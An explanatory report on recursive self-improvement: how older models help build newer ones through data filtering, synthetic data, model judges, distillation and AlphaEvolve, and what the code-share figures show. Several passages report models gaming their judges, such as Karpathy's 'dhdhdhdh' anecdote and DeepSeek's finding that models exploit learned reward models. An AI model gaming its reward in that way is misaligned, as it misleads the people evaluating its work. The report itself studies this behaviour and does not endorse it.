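# Has AI been improving AI for years? The claim, the evidence and what it says about a sudden leap

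## What is being claimed, and by whom?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. In September 2026, several leading AI companies said they were getting close to it, and the heads of some of them joined a call to slow the field down. On September 19, the Los Angeles Times published an Associated Press article on the subject, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* John Thickstun, an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell University who studies ways to control the behavior of AI models, was fairly unimpressed. He told the reporters that, in a more modest sense, AI has been helping to improve AI for some time.

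The reporters quote Thickstun directly on the part about code. He says models have worked for years "in supportive roles", and that developers rely on "the past generation of models" for code used in the systems that produce the next one. The reporters paraphrase the more contestable part. They write that prominent researchers, including OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, have experimented for years with getting AI models to train and improve new AI systems, and they give Thickstun's verdict on those efforts as "minor improvements, but not big creative leaps". It is unclear whether Thickstun brought up Karpathy himself, which experiments he had in mind, or what he would have accepted as a big leap.

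Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at UC Santa Cruz who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, disagrees with him in the same report. The report paraphrases Aguirre as saying that AI companies today are much closer to the bigger leaps. He cites charts from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which he says "more and more of research is being done by the AI". Anthropic had announced that week that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. By "leads" the company means that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. Aguirre also argues that research will speed up as AI takes on more of it, because AI works much faster than people do. He is not a neutral reader of the charts, since he calls the whole effort probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

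Aguirre's description of a trend doesn't strictly contradict Thickstun's description of the record, because a poor record up to some date is compatible with a steep trend after it.

Remarks like Thickstun's bundle together three claims, which need separate evidence:

1. Older models already help to build newer ones, and have done so for years.
2. When people have set AI to train AI, the gains have been small.
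3. What is going on therefore differs from a sudden leap, meaning a rise in AI capability over weeks or months that would have taken years at the earlier pace, caused by AI doing AI research.

Thickstun does not state the last of these claims outright, but the reporters contrast his "more grounded view" with the fear of a runaway superintelligence, and most readers will infer it. However, some of the claims could be true and others false. Older models could write nearly all the code for newer ones without the newer ones arriving any sooner. And if the early attempts to have AI train AI gained little because the models of the day were weak, we can learn little from those attempts about what strong models will do.

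### How a language model is built

What "help" could mean here depends on the work involved in building a model. In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a simple ChatGPT clone, and he discussed many of those steps in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Commercial models are vastly larger but are built in much the same order.

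A developer starts building a model by gathering an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. Karpathy says that a random document from a leading laboratory's collection is usually garbage, such as strings of stock tickers. People decide where to look for text, what to pay for and what to throw out. An older model can do some of the sorting and write new text for the collection. Karpathy expects much of the future improvement to come from capable models refining the data for later ones.

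Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer sets up a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (around a trillion in the biggest models, by Karpathy's estimate), gives it a stretch of text and has it predict what comes next. A training program then adjusts each number slightly to make the right prediction more likely, and repeats this over the whole collection of text. The result is a kind of autocomplete with a great deal of knowledge in it. People choose the size and layout of the network and the settings of the training program, usually after trials on small models. An older model can suggest settings and run the trials. It can also be used for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a better one. Karpathy thinks almost every small model is now made this way.

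Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions, reasons and uses tools. The developer first trains the model on example conversations, which people or an older model can write. The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a math problem, hundreds of times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes every step of the successful attempts more likely. If there is no answer key, an older model can score the attempts.

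Karpathy gives an example of why people still have to supervise this. In one training run with a model as judge, the scores suddenly jumped until the student model appeared to have solved mathematics completely. The researchers read its solutions and found that they began sensibly, then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had never seen a string like that and happened to give it full marks.

After training a model, developers evaluate it by running it on test questions and probing it for dangerous or unwanted behavior. They then decide whether to release it or change something and try again. Older models can write test questions and grade answers. Deciding what the results mean and what to try next is harder to hand over to them, because a mistake can waste a whole training run.

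All these stages depend on training code, small programs called kernels that carry out the arithmetic on the chips, the chips themselves, and the data centers that house them. An older model can write or speed up much of the software, and AI programs can help lay out chips, but people still have to build the data centers.

Karpathy's impression is that progress comes from all of these at once, "everything plus 20%", with no single ingredient dominating. If that is right, a model that is brilliant at one job, such as writing kernels, improves the final product by less than its skill at that job would suggest, because the rest of the work goes on as before. Some of the work is also a poor fit for AI of any kind. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, from June 2026, gives the example of negotiating to acquire a collection of scientific papers that nobody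 has digitized. But the same article cautions against listing the safe jobs in advance, since designing new algorithms looked like one of them until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began to do it.

### Two meanings of one term

In each of the steps above, an older model works on its successor alongside many people and other programs, and no model rewrites itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reasonably asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. Salvaggio credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with popularizing the term.

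The idea behind it is older. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, set it out in a 1965 paper, which some later writers cite as Good (1966). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good assumes a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, so his conclusion doesn't follow for a model that does part of the job under supervision. Years of experience with such models don't refute it either.

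People now use the term for both situations. The Associated Press reporters found that some of the leading companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the words for AI that pursues the goal fully autonomously. The two meanings need separate names:

- *Assisted improvement* is the loose sense. Older models do part of the work on newer ones, while people set the goals, judge the results and decide.
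- A *closed loop* is the strict sense. AI carries out every step of building its successor, and no human contribution is needed.

News coverage switches between the strict and loose senses. TimesLIVE's explainer *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) describes an AI system improving itself "with little to no help from humans", which is close to the strict sense. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* begins with the loose sense, an AI system that "helps build a better version of itself", but later notes that the fully autonomous version did not yet exist as of June 2026.

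The companies' own announcements mostly fall in the middle. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028. The announcement uses "full RSI" for a later stage, which OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach safely. Anthropic's 26% is the share of tasks that Claude leads, so it measures how far assisted improvement has gone. Anthropic has not said how close it is to a closed loop. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, instead wants advanced AI that works within limits, and he rejects the idea of an unbounded, highly autonomous system.

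Two well-informed people may agree on every fact and still answer "years ago" and "not yet" when asked whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has in a sense given both answers. A 2022 forum post lists his newsletter among the places that had described recursive self-improvement as already happening. In 2026 he gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement. The forecast doesn't contradict the earlier description, because it is about the closed loop.

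This confusion also affects policy. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, separates "weak" from "strong" recursion. It supports laws that forbid companies to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. But it warns that fear of this one danger could lead to rules against using AI to improve AI at all, which it calls "a longstanding practice in the field". This is claim 1 used as an argument about regulation, by someone whose employer would be subject to that regulation.

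I would not want the two definitions to suggest a clean border, though.

Assisted improvement ranges from a programmer in 2021 accepting an occasional suggestion from an autocomplete tool to an agent working for days from a single instruction while a supervisor checks in. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, run it and try again. The claim that "this has been going on for years" is true of the whole range, but it doesn't show where in that range the field is now.

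### Earlier versions of the claim

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the case at length in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that advances in AI make it possible to automate and speed up human tasks bit by bit, and that the parts of AI research not yet automated are human tasks, so advances in AI will automate and speed up those parts too. He pointed to programs from 2017 that searched for better training settings, learning rules and network designs. He granted that people still had to define the options these programs searched through, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

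So he makes claim 1 and something like claim 2, but he was not arguing that progress would stay slow. He was arguing that a whole technology improves as its tools improve, rather than a single machine rewriting itself. His later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, describes "a gradual accumulation of capabilities, not sudden systemic leaps". That sounds like claim 3, but he adds that while relaxing one bottleneck in research brings only incremental change, breaking all of them would mean a revolution. He also assumes that research tasks will eventually be fully automated.

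The forum post that mentions Clark, *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* (Woodside, 2022), opens with the sentence "Recursive self-improvement is already here." Woodside says the point is far from original and credits Drexler, Clark and the AI scientist Yann LeCun. The post adds a dated list of seven examples. The earliest, from 2016, include game-playing programs that got better by playing against themselves and an AI system that cut the cost of cooling data centers. The latest, from 2022, include neural networks that helped design the chips that neural networks run on. Woodside added more examples that December in a follow-up, *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, and the collection later moved to a Center for AI Safety site, *Examples of AI Improving AI*.

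The list is good evidence against the statement in TimesLIVE that early systems could not meaningfully contribute to their own development, unless "meaningfully" is read very strictly. It is weaker support for Thickstun. Cheaper cooling does not make any model more capable, and a program that teaches itself Go does not build a successor of the kind he describes. Of the seven examples, only GitHub Copilot, a 2021 autocomplete tool for programmers, matches his description of models that write code for AI systems. Woodside's only evidence for that example was his own experience and the presumption that some AI engineers were using it.

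Woodside wrote in 2022 that people are slow and that their part in the work was what prevented a sudden takeoff. He expected that part to shrink, and said the change "could very well feel sudden, but it won't be unprecedented". One reader suggested using his list to convince skeptics that recursive self-improvement is real. Woodside treated the long history of AI helping AI as a warning, while Thickstun, four years later, uses much the same history to calm people down.

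Karpathy traces the history back furthest. In the October 2025 interview, Patel first brought up compilers, the programs that translate readable code into instructions for a machine. He observed that compilers and better programming languages had made programmers more productive without setting off an intelligence explosion. Karpathy extended the comparison, describing one continuum of recursive self-improvement that runs through code editors, type checking, search engines and compilers to today's agents, with people doing a little less of the low-level work each time. Asked later whether true human-level AI would bring an intelligence explosion, he said yes, but that "we're in an intelligence explosion already and have been for decades", and he called it business as usual.

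If Google Search counts as recursive self-improvement, then so does almost any useful tool. The claim that it has gone on for decades can then hardly be false, and we learn little from it about language models in particular. *AIs accelerating AI research*, a 2023 forum post, had already suggested that language models might bring bigger and broader gains than earlier tools, and that the gains might keep growing with each jump in scale. Patel objected that a real replacement for a human worker is labor, whereas a compiler only aids labor. Karpathy replied that computers had replaced labor too, and added that he was willing to be convinced either way.

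The smooth curve Karpathy describes is economic growth, which he expects to continue at its usual rate of about 2% a year. A sudden leap, as defined above, is a jump in what AI can do, and it could happen inside a few laboratories long before it showed up in national accounts. So claim 3 could be wrong even if Karpathy is right about the economy.

Elon Musk starts from nearly the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. In March 2026 he said of the Grok models made by his company xAI that "every successive model is built by the one before it", with people "less and less in the loop". He conceded that the process was not yet fully automated, but thought it might be by the end of the year and would be no later than 2027. "Built by" is therefore loose wording for models that help people build their successors. According to the summary of the conversation in TeamDay's *Elon Musk*, he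 was then asked whether a hard takeoff, roughly what this report calls a sudden leap, would follow once the process was fully automated. "We're in the hard takeoff," he answered. "Right now." He gave no figures for how much of the work Grok was doing, and he admitted in the same conversation that Grok was behind its rivals at coding, which Thickstun says older models have been doing for years.

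## How do older models supply the data, feedback and software for newer ones?

Musk gave no details of how one Grok helps to build the next. Other developers have published technical reports describing how their older models helped build newer ones. This help went well beyond the ordinary programming that Thickstun mentions.

### Selecting training text

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used Llama 2 to help select training data for Llama 3. Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion adjustable numbers, on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), many of them from the web. That is too much text for people to sort, and running a large model over all of it would be slow and expensive. Instead, the team wrote a description of good quality and had Llama 2's chat version label whether each page in a sample met it. They then trained a small, fast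 classifier on those labels and used it to score the rest. Other classifiers, also trained on Llama 2's labels, identified pages with code or mathematical reasoning.

People wrote the standard that Llama 2 applied. They also trained small models on candidate data mixes to see which did best, then chose a final mix of about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages.

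It is hard to say how much of Llama 3's improvement came from the filtering. Meta credits both larger scale and better, more varied data. The largest Llama 3 model took almost 50 times as much computation to pretrain as the largest Llama 2 model.

Other projects have done the same. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes the Phi models and the open FineWeb-Edu project as filtering pages by educational value, and notes that Meta has not released the details of how it trained its own classifier. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) is about the pitfalls of such filters. As its title suggests, one is that a filter may favor pages that resemble an encyclopedia entry, whether or not they teach much.

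### Writing new training text

*Self-Instruct* (2022) had a model write its own training data. The model, GPT-3 before any post-training, usually responded to an instruction with irrelevant or repetitive text and did not stop where it should have.

Researchers and their labmates wrote 175 example tasks. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two from its own earlier output, and had it write more. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. A program removed instructions that were too similar to existing ones and obvious failures, such as answers that just repeated the input. About 52,000 instructions remained, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them.

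Training on machine-written examples raised GPT-3's score on 119 language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by how much the wording of each answer overlapped with a reference answer. A version that OpenAI had trained with human-written examples and private user data scored 40.8. But when one of the researchers checked 200 of the machine-written examples, only 54% were right in every respect.

Such faulty data probably worked so well because GPT-3 mostly learned what an answer looks like and when to end it, which even wrong answers can show. Another result in the same paper fits this explanation. Training GPT-3 on the benchmark's own human-made training set gave a score of 49.5, and adding the machine-written examples raised it only to 51.6. That gain of about 2 points compares with 33 points when the model had no other instruction data.

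In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 team reported that most of its post-training data came from models. It generated more than 2.7 million examples for code alone. Training on examples from a larger, more competent model significantly improved the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The team ran into the method's main limit with its largest version, which has 405 billion parameters. Training on its own examples did not help that model and could even make it worse, because it could learn from its own mistakes as if they were correct.

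Meta addressed this problem by running the code. The model read a random snippet of real code, wrote a programming problem inspired by it, and then wrote a solution and a set of tests. Ordinary software tools checked the solution for errors and ran it against the tests. If something failed, the model received the error message and tried again. The team kept only the examples that eventually passed every check, which came to about a million. Around 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and right after correction.

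This check is not fully independent, because the model wrote the tests and could change them after a failure. The team claims only that the check approximates correctness. Still, whether a program runs or crashes does not depend on the model's predictions, so the error messages provide information the model did not already have.

The importance of filtering synthetic examples depends on the task. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), which tested models that answer questions about images, leaving the examples unfiltered lowered the score from 73.0 to 72.2 on one benchmark and from 63.3 to 58.8 on another. The filters need checking too, and the survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) suggests calibrating them by having people review a small sample of the output.

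Recent reports treat all this as routine. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes training prompts drawn from public data, synthetic text and users' sessions. Both fixed rules and models checked their quality. The model's developers restricted the science questions to ones with a single answer that can be determined. That makes sense if every example has to pass a check, but it also skews the training data toward questions that are easy to check.

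The older model can also come from a different company. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to write tasks and worked examples for training models to work at a computer's command line. The researchers chose it because it did well on a test of that skill. People then removed tasks that overlapped with the test questions, examples that revealed which model had written them, and responses containing Chinese characters.

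Two other results from 2026 suggest that synthetic data has become more than a cheap substitute for human work. *FrontierSmith* (2026) describes a system that rewrites programming problems with definite answers into open-ended ones, whose solutions can always be improved. On a test of open-ended programming, a model with 9 billion parameters scored 5.4 after training on the original problems, 10.6 after training on the rewritten ones and 11.2 after training on problems that people had curated. A model with 27 billion parameters did better with the rewritten problems, scoring 19.8, than with the curated ones, scoring 14.0.

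*It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest, pretraining a model entirely on synthetic text generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. An identical model pretrained on web text gave no valid answers before post-training, and afterward it still scored more than ten points below the model trained on synthetic text. The result is striking for a model with 600 million parameters, but it is unclear whether the recipe would work for one like the largest Llama 3, which is almost 700 times as large. The models that wrote the synthetic text had presumably learned from the web themselves, so the new model still learned indirectly from people's writing there.

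### Judging answers

Post-training needs feedback on the model's answers as well as data. In the standard method of the early 2020s, people picked the better of two answers. Developers trained a preference model to predict those choices, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training the preference model typically took tens of thousands of human choices.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some of those people with a model. They wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, instead of being evasive. The "constitution" is a list of about ten principles in plain English. The training has two stages.

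In the first stage, the researchers gave a model requests that crowdworkers had designed to provoke harmful answers, such as for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. The model had so far been trained only to be helpful, so it often complied. The researchers then had it criticize its answer in light of one of the principles and rewrite it accordingly. They repeated this several times with principles drawn at random, and trained a pretrained model on the final versions.

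In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and another model chose the one that better fit one of the principles. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness. They then used the preference model to produce the finished assistant through reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers preferred the result to earlier models that had learned harmlessness from human labels. So by 2022 a model could do this part of the judging at least as well as the people it replaced. People still chose the principles (in a "fairly ad hoc" way, by the researchers' own account), wrote the harmful requests and supplied all the judgments about helpfulness. The method changed how the assistant behaves and was not meant to improve its mathematics or programming, so it provides little evidence about AI making AI more capable.

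Judges that score reasoning have had a more mixed record. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model called R1 and an earlier experimental version, R1-Zero. For everyday conversation, the company's previous model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of answers. It judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, because a judge may favor whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and trained a reward model on them.

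DeepSeek decided against using a learned judge for mathematics, coding and logic. Its researchers had seen models in large training runs get high scores from such judges without doing the task, as in Karpathy's story of the student model that wrote "dhdhdhdh". Instead, a simple program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code on test cases. With that reward, R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, which is well above the average human competitor. This is one of the best-known jumps in recent AI, and although R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3's pretrained network, no older model wrote reasoning examples for it or judged its attempts.

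R1 used the learned judge only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of reinforcement learning. The researchers found that training with the judge for longer could lead the model to exploit it.

The Llama 3 team had earlier versions of the model grade coding examples for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. Performance on benchmarks then fell because the strict grading had mostly removed the hard problems, so the team revised answers to the hardest ones until they passed. It also found that its two automatic measures of quality, a reward model and a prompted Llama, often disagreed, and it kept examples that either one rated highly. Human annotators still compared answers through all six rounds of post-training, using harder prompts as the model improved.

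### Teaching smaller models

The R1 project also produced the standard example of distillation. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's worked solutions and released them. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), two of them, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, did better than OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning. Distillation also worked better than training a small model with the same reinforcement learning that had produced the large model's abilities.

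That second finding matters for Thickstun's claim because the older model passed on a skill that the smaller one could not have learned as well by practicing. But the student only approaches the ability of a model that already exists, though at a much lower cost. Meta's experiments showed the same pattern, since the two smaller Llamas gained from a better model's examples and the largest had no better model to learn from. Distillation therefore explains a lot about why small models have improved so quickly, but much less about how the best models get better.

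DeepSeek built the first of the two distilled models on Alibaba's Qwen and the second on Meta's Llama, so neither is a successor to R1 in the sense used here.

Researchers have since begun to automate the choice of training material as well. In *Ask to Distill* (2026), a model learns to write mathematics questions that suit a particular pair of teacher and student models. The researchers still had to clean up its output by cutting the remarks it tended to add after a good question and using a separate model to remove near-duplicates.

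### Speeding up software and chips

AlphaEvolve is the clearest case of a language model improving the machinery behind its own training. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it as a system that improves a program by trial and error, with language models proposing the changes. It works as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that runs any version of the program and returns a score.
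2. The system picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt together with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit. The original system used two Gemini models, a fast one for producing many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the test. It can start with easy tests and drop weak candidates before the expensive ones.
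5. The promising versions go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel that helps train its Gemini models. The kernel multiplies large tables of numbers by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the tables and the details of the chip. Engineers usually write a rule by hand for choosing the size, or search for a good size again whenever the shapes change. AlphaEvolve found a better rule by scoring candidates on how long the kernel took to run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The rule changed only the tile size and not the multiplication itself, so the answers remained correct. The researchers used half of the table shapes for the search and kept the other half to test whether the rule worked on new shapes.

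The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall saving was much smaller because the kernel is a small part of training. Running 1.23 times as fast cuts the kernel's time by about 19% (1 − 1/1.23). If that shortened the whole run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the run (1/19), so even cutting the kernel's time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

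A 1% saving on a run of that size is worth a significant amount of money, but it would shorten a 100-day run by only a day. It also produces the same model slightly sooner or cheaper, rather than a better model.

The time saved for engineers may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say that the optimization took days instead of several months of dedicated work, while Google DeepMind (2025) said in its announcement that such work used to take weeks. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* adds that a new network design is sometimes practical at a large scale only if its kernels are fast. If kernels become quicker to write, researchers can try designs that they would otherwise have dropped. This is plausible, but the 1% figure doesn't measure this effect or rule it out.

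AlphaEvolve's other results at Google are uneven. One is a formula, a few lines long, for ranking machines when assigning jobs in Google's data centers. A machine can run out of memory while its processors sit idle, which wastes capacity. The researchers tested the formula on a simulator and on recent workloads before using it everywhere. It recovers 0.7% of Google's computing on average, which is a large amount of hardware, though presumably only part of it goes to training AI.

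AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, a central operation in language models, by up to 32.5%. But this was in a setup for running a finished model, so it does not shorten training.

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from one chip circuit, and that the ordinary design software independently caught the same improvement later in the process. This is a weaker result than Google Cloud suggests when it tells customers that AlphaEvolve accelerated the design of the next TPUs by discovering more efficient arithmetic circuits.

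Comparing AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch, gives some reason to doubt that such gains will stay small. FunSearch could change only a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of attempts, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs thousands of attempts. AlphaEvolve also does better as the underlying model improves, whereas FunSearch did no better with larger language models. If that continues, a better Gemini will make AlphaEvolve better, which will make the next Gemini cheaper to train. So far, the only published gain from that last step is the 1% reduction in training time.

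Others have taken up the approach. Laurynas Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, has announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available to the company's cloud customers. An open-source version called OpenEvolve came out in 2025, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites three more such systems from February and March 2026. Much of the work is on kernels. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) cites an Nvidia post, published three months before AlphaEvolve's release, about generating kernels with DeepSeek-R1. *Autopoiesis* (2026) cites KernelEvolve, a system at Meta that writes kernels for several kinds of AI chip.

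*Kernel-Smith* (2026) explains that kernels suit this method so well because a computer can measure both their correctness and their speed. Kernel-Smith scores each candidate on whether it compiles, whether its results match a reference program, and how much time it saves. Most research questions have no such test, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that need experiments by hand.

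Even where a test is possible, people have to build a good one. When engineers adapted AlphaEvolve to speed up encryption code, a programmer still supplied expert instructions, a first program and the scoring (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small detectors that read a model's internal signals. The researchers typically began with a short run, worked out why the results looked worse on measures that AlphaEvolve was not optimizing, fixed the test and ran it again for longer. The paper advises making the test as robust as possible, since a long search tends to exploit any weakness in it. The mathematical experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

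## How much of the code for new models do older models write?

AlphaEvolve improves small pieces of code that Google runs on an enormous scale. Most of the code behind a new model does more ordinary work, such as collecting data, starting training runs, catching crashes and plotting results. Thickstun presumably meant this kind of code when he told the reporters that developers rely on the past generation of models. Google and Anthropic have both announced how much of their code AI writes, and their figures help show when developers came to rely on it.

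### When AI began to write most of the code

| Company | Date | Share written by AI | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | 25% | New code across the company |
| Google | Fall 2025 | 50% | New code across the company |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code across the company |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged lines that it can attribute to Claude |
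| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines that it can attribute to Claude |

The Anthropic figures come from the company's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Programmers "merge" code when they add it to the shared codebase, so the figure leaves out throwaway scripts and experiments. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more with those included. The company considers its lower figure conservative, partly because other programs, rather than people, produced some of the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude.

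Google's figures cover all the software it builds, much of it unrelated to training AI, and Anthropic's cover its whole codebase, including the website where customers use Claude. Neither company's figures separate out the code for new models.

The early figures also look inconsistent. Google's figure for October 2024 is a quarter of its new code, while Anthropic's is in the "low single digits", even though Anthropic makes one of the leading coding models. The two companies were probably counting different things. From 2023 to early 2025, Anthropic's staff asked a chatbot for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their text editors, and it is hard to trace a pasted line back to the chatbot. The company acknowledges gaps in its method of attributing code. Its figure for those years may therefore be too low, which would make the rise since then less steep than it looks.

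Counting the lines of code each engineer merges per day doesn't require attributing them to a person or a model. At Anthropic, this number stayed flat from 2021 through 2024, so any code people pasted from chatbots did not lead them to merge more. It began to climb in 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that could run code as well as suggest it. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, puts output per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second (Kwa, 2026).

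In September 2023 Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might take off, told an audience at Anthropic that models were already helping with AI development through tools such as Copilot. He called the resulting speedup minor and expected more from future systems.

Developers have used AI lightly to write code since at least Copilot in 2021, but heavy use is much more recent. AI reached half of Google's new code only in the fall of 2025, and Kwa thinks it was writing most of Anthropic's by the end of that year. People wrote nearly all the code for the models of 2023 and 2024, with some help from AI. This matters for the argument that AI has long written code for AI without anything dramatic happening, because developers used it only lightly for most of that time.

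### What the models did

OpenAI has described the work in more detail. In February 2026, its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* announced a new model for Codex, the company's coding agent, and called it OpenAI's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to help develop later ones.

The announcement gives these examples:

- Researchers used Codex to monitor the training run and find bugs in it. Codex also tracked patterns over the course of training, proposed fixes and built applications that let researchers compare the new model's behavior with that of earlier ones.
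- Engineers used it to improve the software that surrounds the model and supplies it with text and tools. When users ran into strange failures, Codex helped to find the causes. During the launch, it adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell.
- One researcher wanted to know how much more the new model got done each time a user gave it an instruction. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions and happy or unhappy replies, applied them to all the session logs and wrote a report.
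- A data scientist built new data pipelines with the model's help, because the results of early testing were too unusual for the standard dashboards.

All of this is useful, and some of it is skilled work, but it is mostly support for a project whose direction people had set. The model does not choose how to train its successor in any of the examples. The announcement is also advertising for a coding product and gives no estimate of the time saved. But OpenAI had already been using its models to write code for some time, and by calling this one the "first" it implied that no earlier model had done enough to deserve the description.

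OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, measured how much the company's researchers use agents. It announced an automated "research intern", whose tasks, by OpenAI's definition, include ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the heaviest tenth were each using more than $7,000.

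Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people in the research organization worked. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. An hour of an agent's time isn't worth the same as an hour of a researcher's, so this doesn't mean the agents were doing three times as much as the people, but it does mean that heavy use at OpenAI was only months old. In response to the announcement, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) likewise wrote that 2026 was the year agents took off in OpenAI's engineering, as they had nearly everywhere else.

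The kind of work changed too. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of that, and much more technical support and monitoring of training runs. OpenAI noticed fewer people posting in one of its main internal channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding office hours for struggling researchers. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. That fraction probably understates their role in planning somewhat, because a decision takes fewer words than a program, but OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

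The agents succeeded more often as the year went on, at least on tasks where OpenAI could tell what had happened. But over six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Since this counts only the successes, agents must have finished fewer than half of all such tasks without help. OpenAI doesn't say whether the interventions were closer to one-line corrections or redesigns.

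Researchers at OpenAI were also each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. However, the company's computing power had also grown a lot over that period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than its measures of activity, because the steps that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of people's time.

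### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic tried to express the division of labor as a single number. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, the source of the 26% figure behind Aguirre's argument. It uses a scale of six automation levels, AL0 to AL5, developed by the research organization Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most:

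- *AL0*: AI plays no part in the work.
- *AL3, "collaborates"*: AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- *AL4, "leads"*: AI does most of a task and a person only supervises.
- *AL5*: AI finds a problem, works out what to do about it, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use, all without a person.

The 26% was for August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, so in roughly two-thirds of the work Claude did large parts while someone directed it closely. Anthropic found no area where Claude had reached AL5. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company means the index to show how close the industry is to a closed loop. By that measure, the industry was still a considerable way from one in August, although about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal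 platform.

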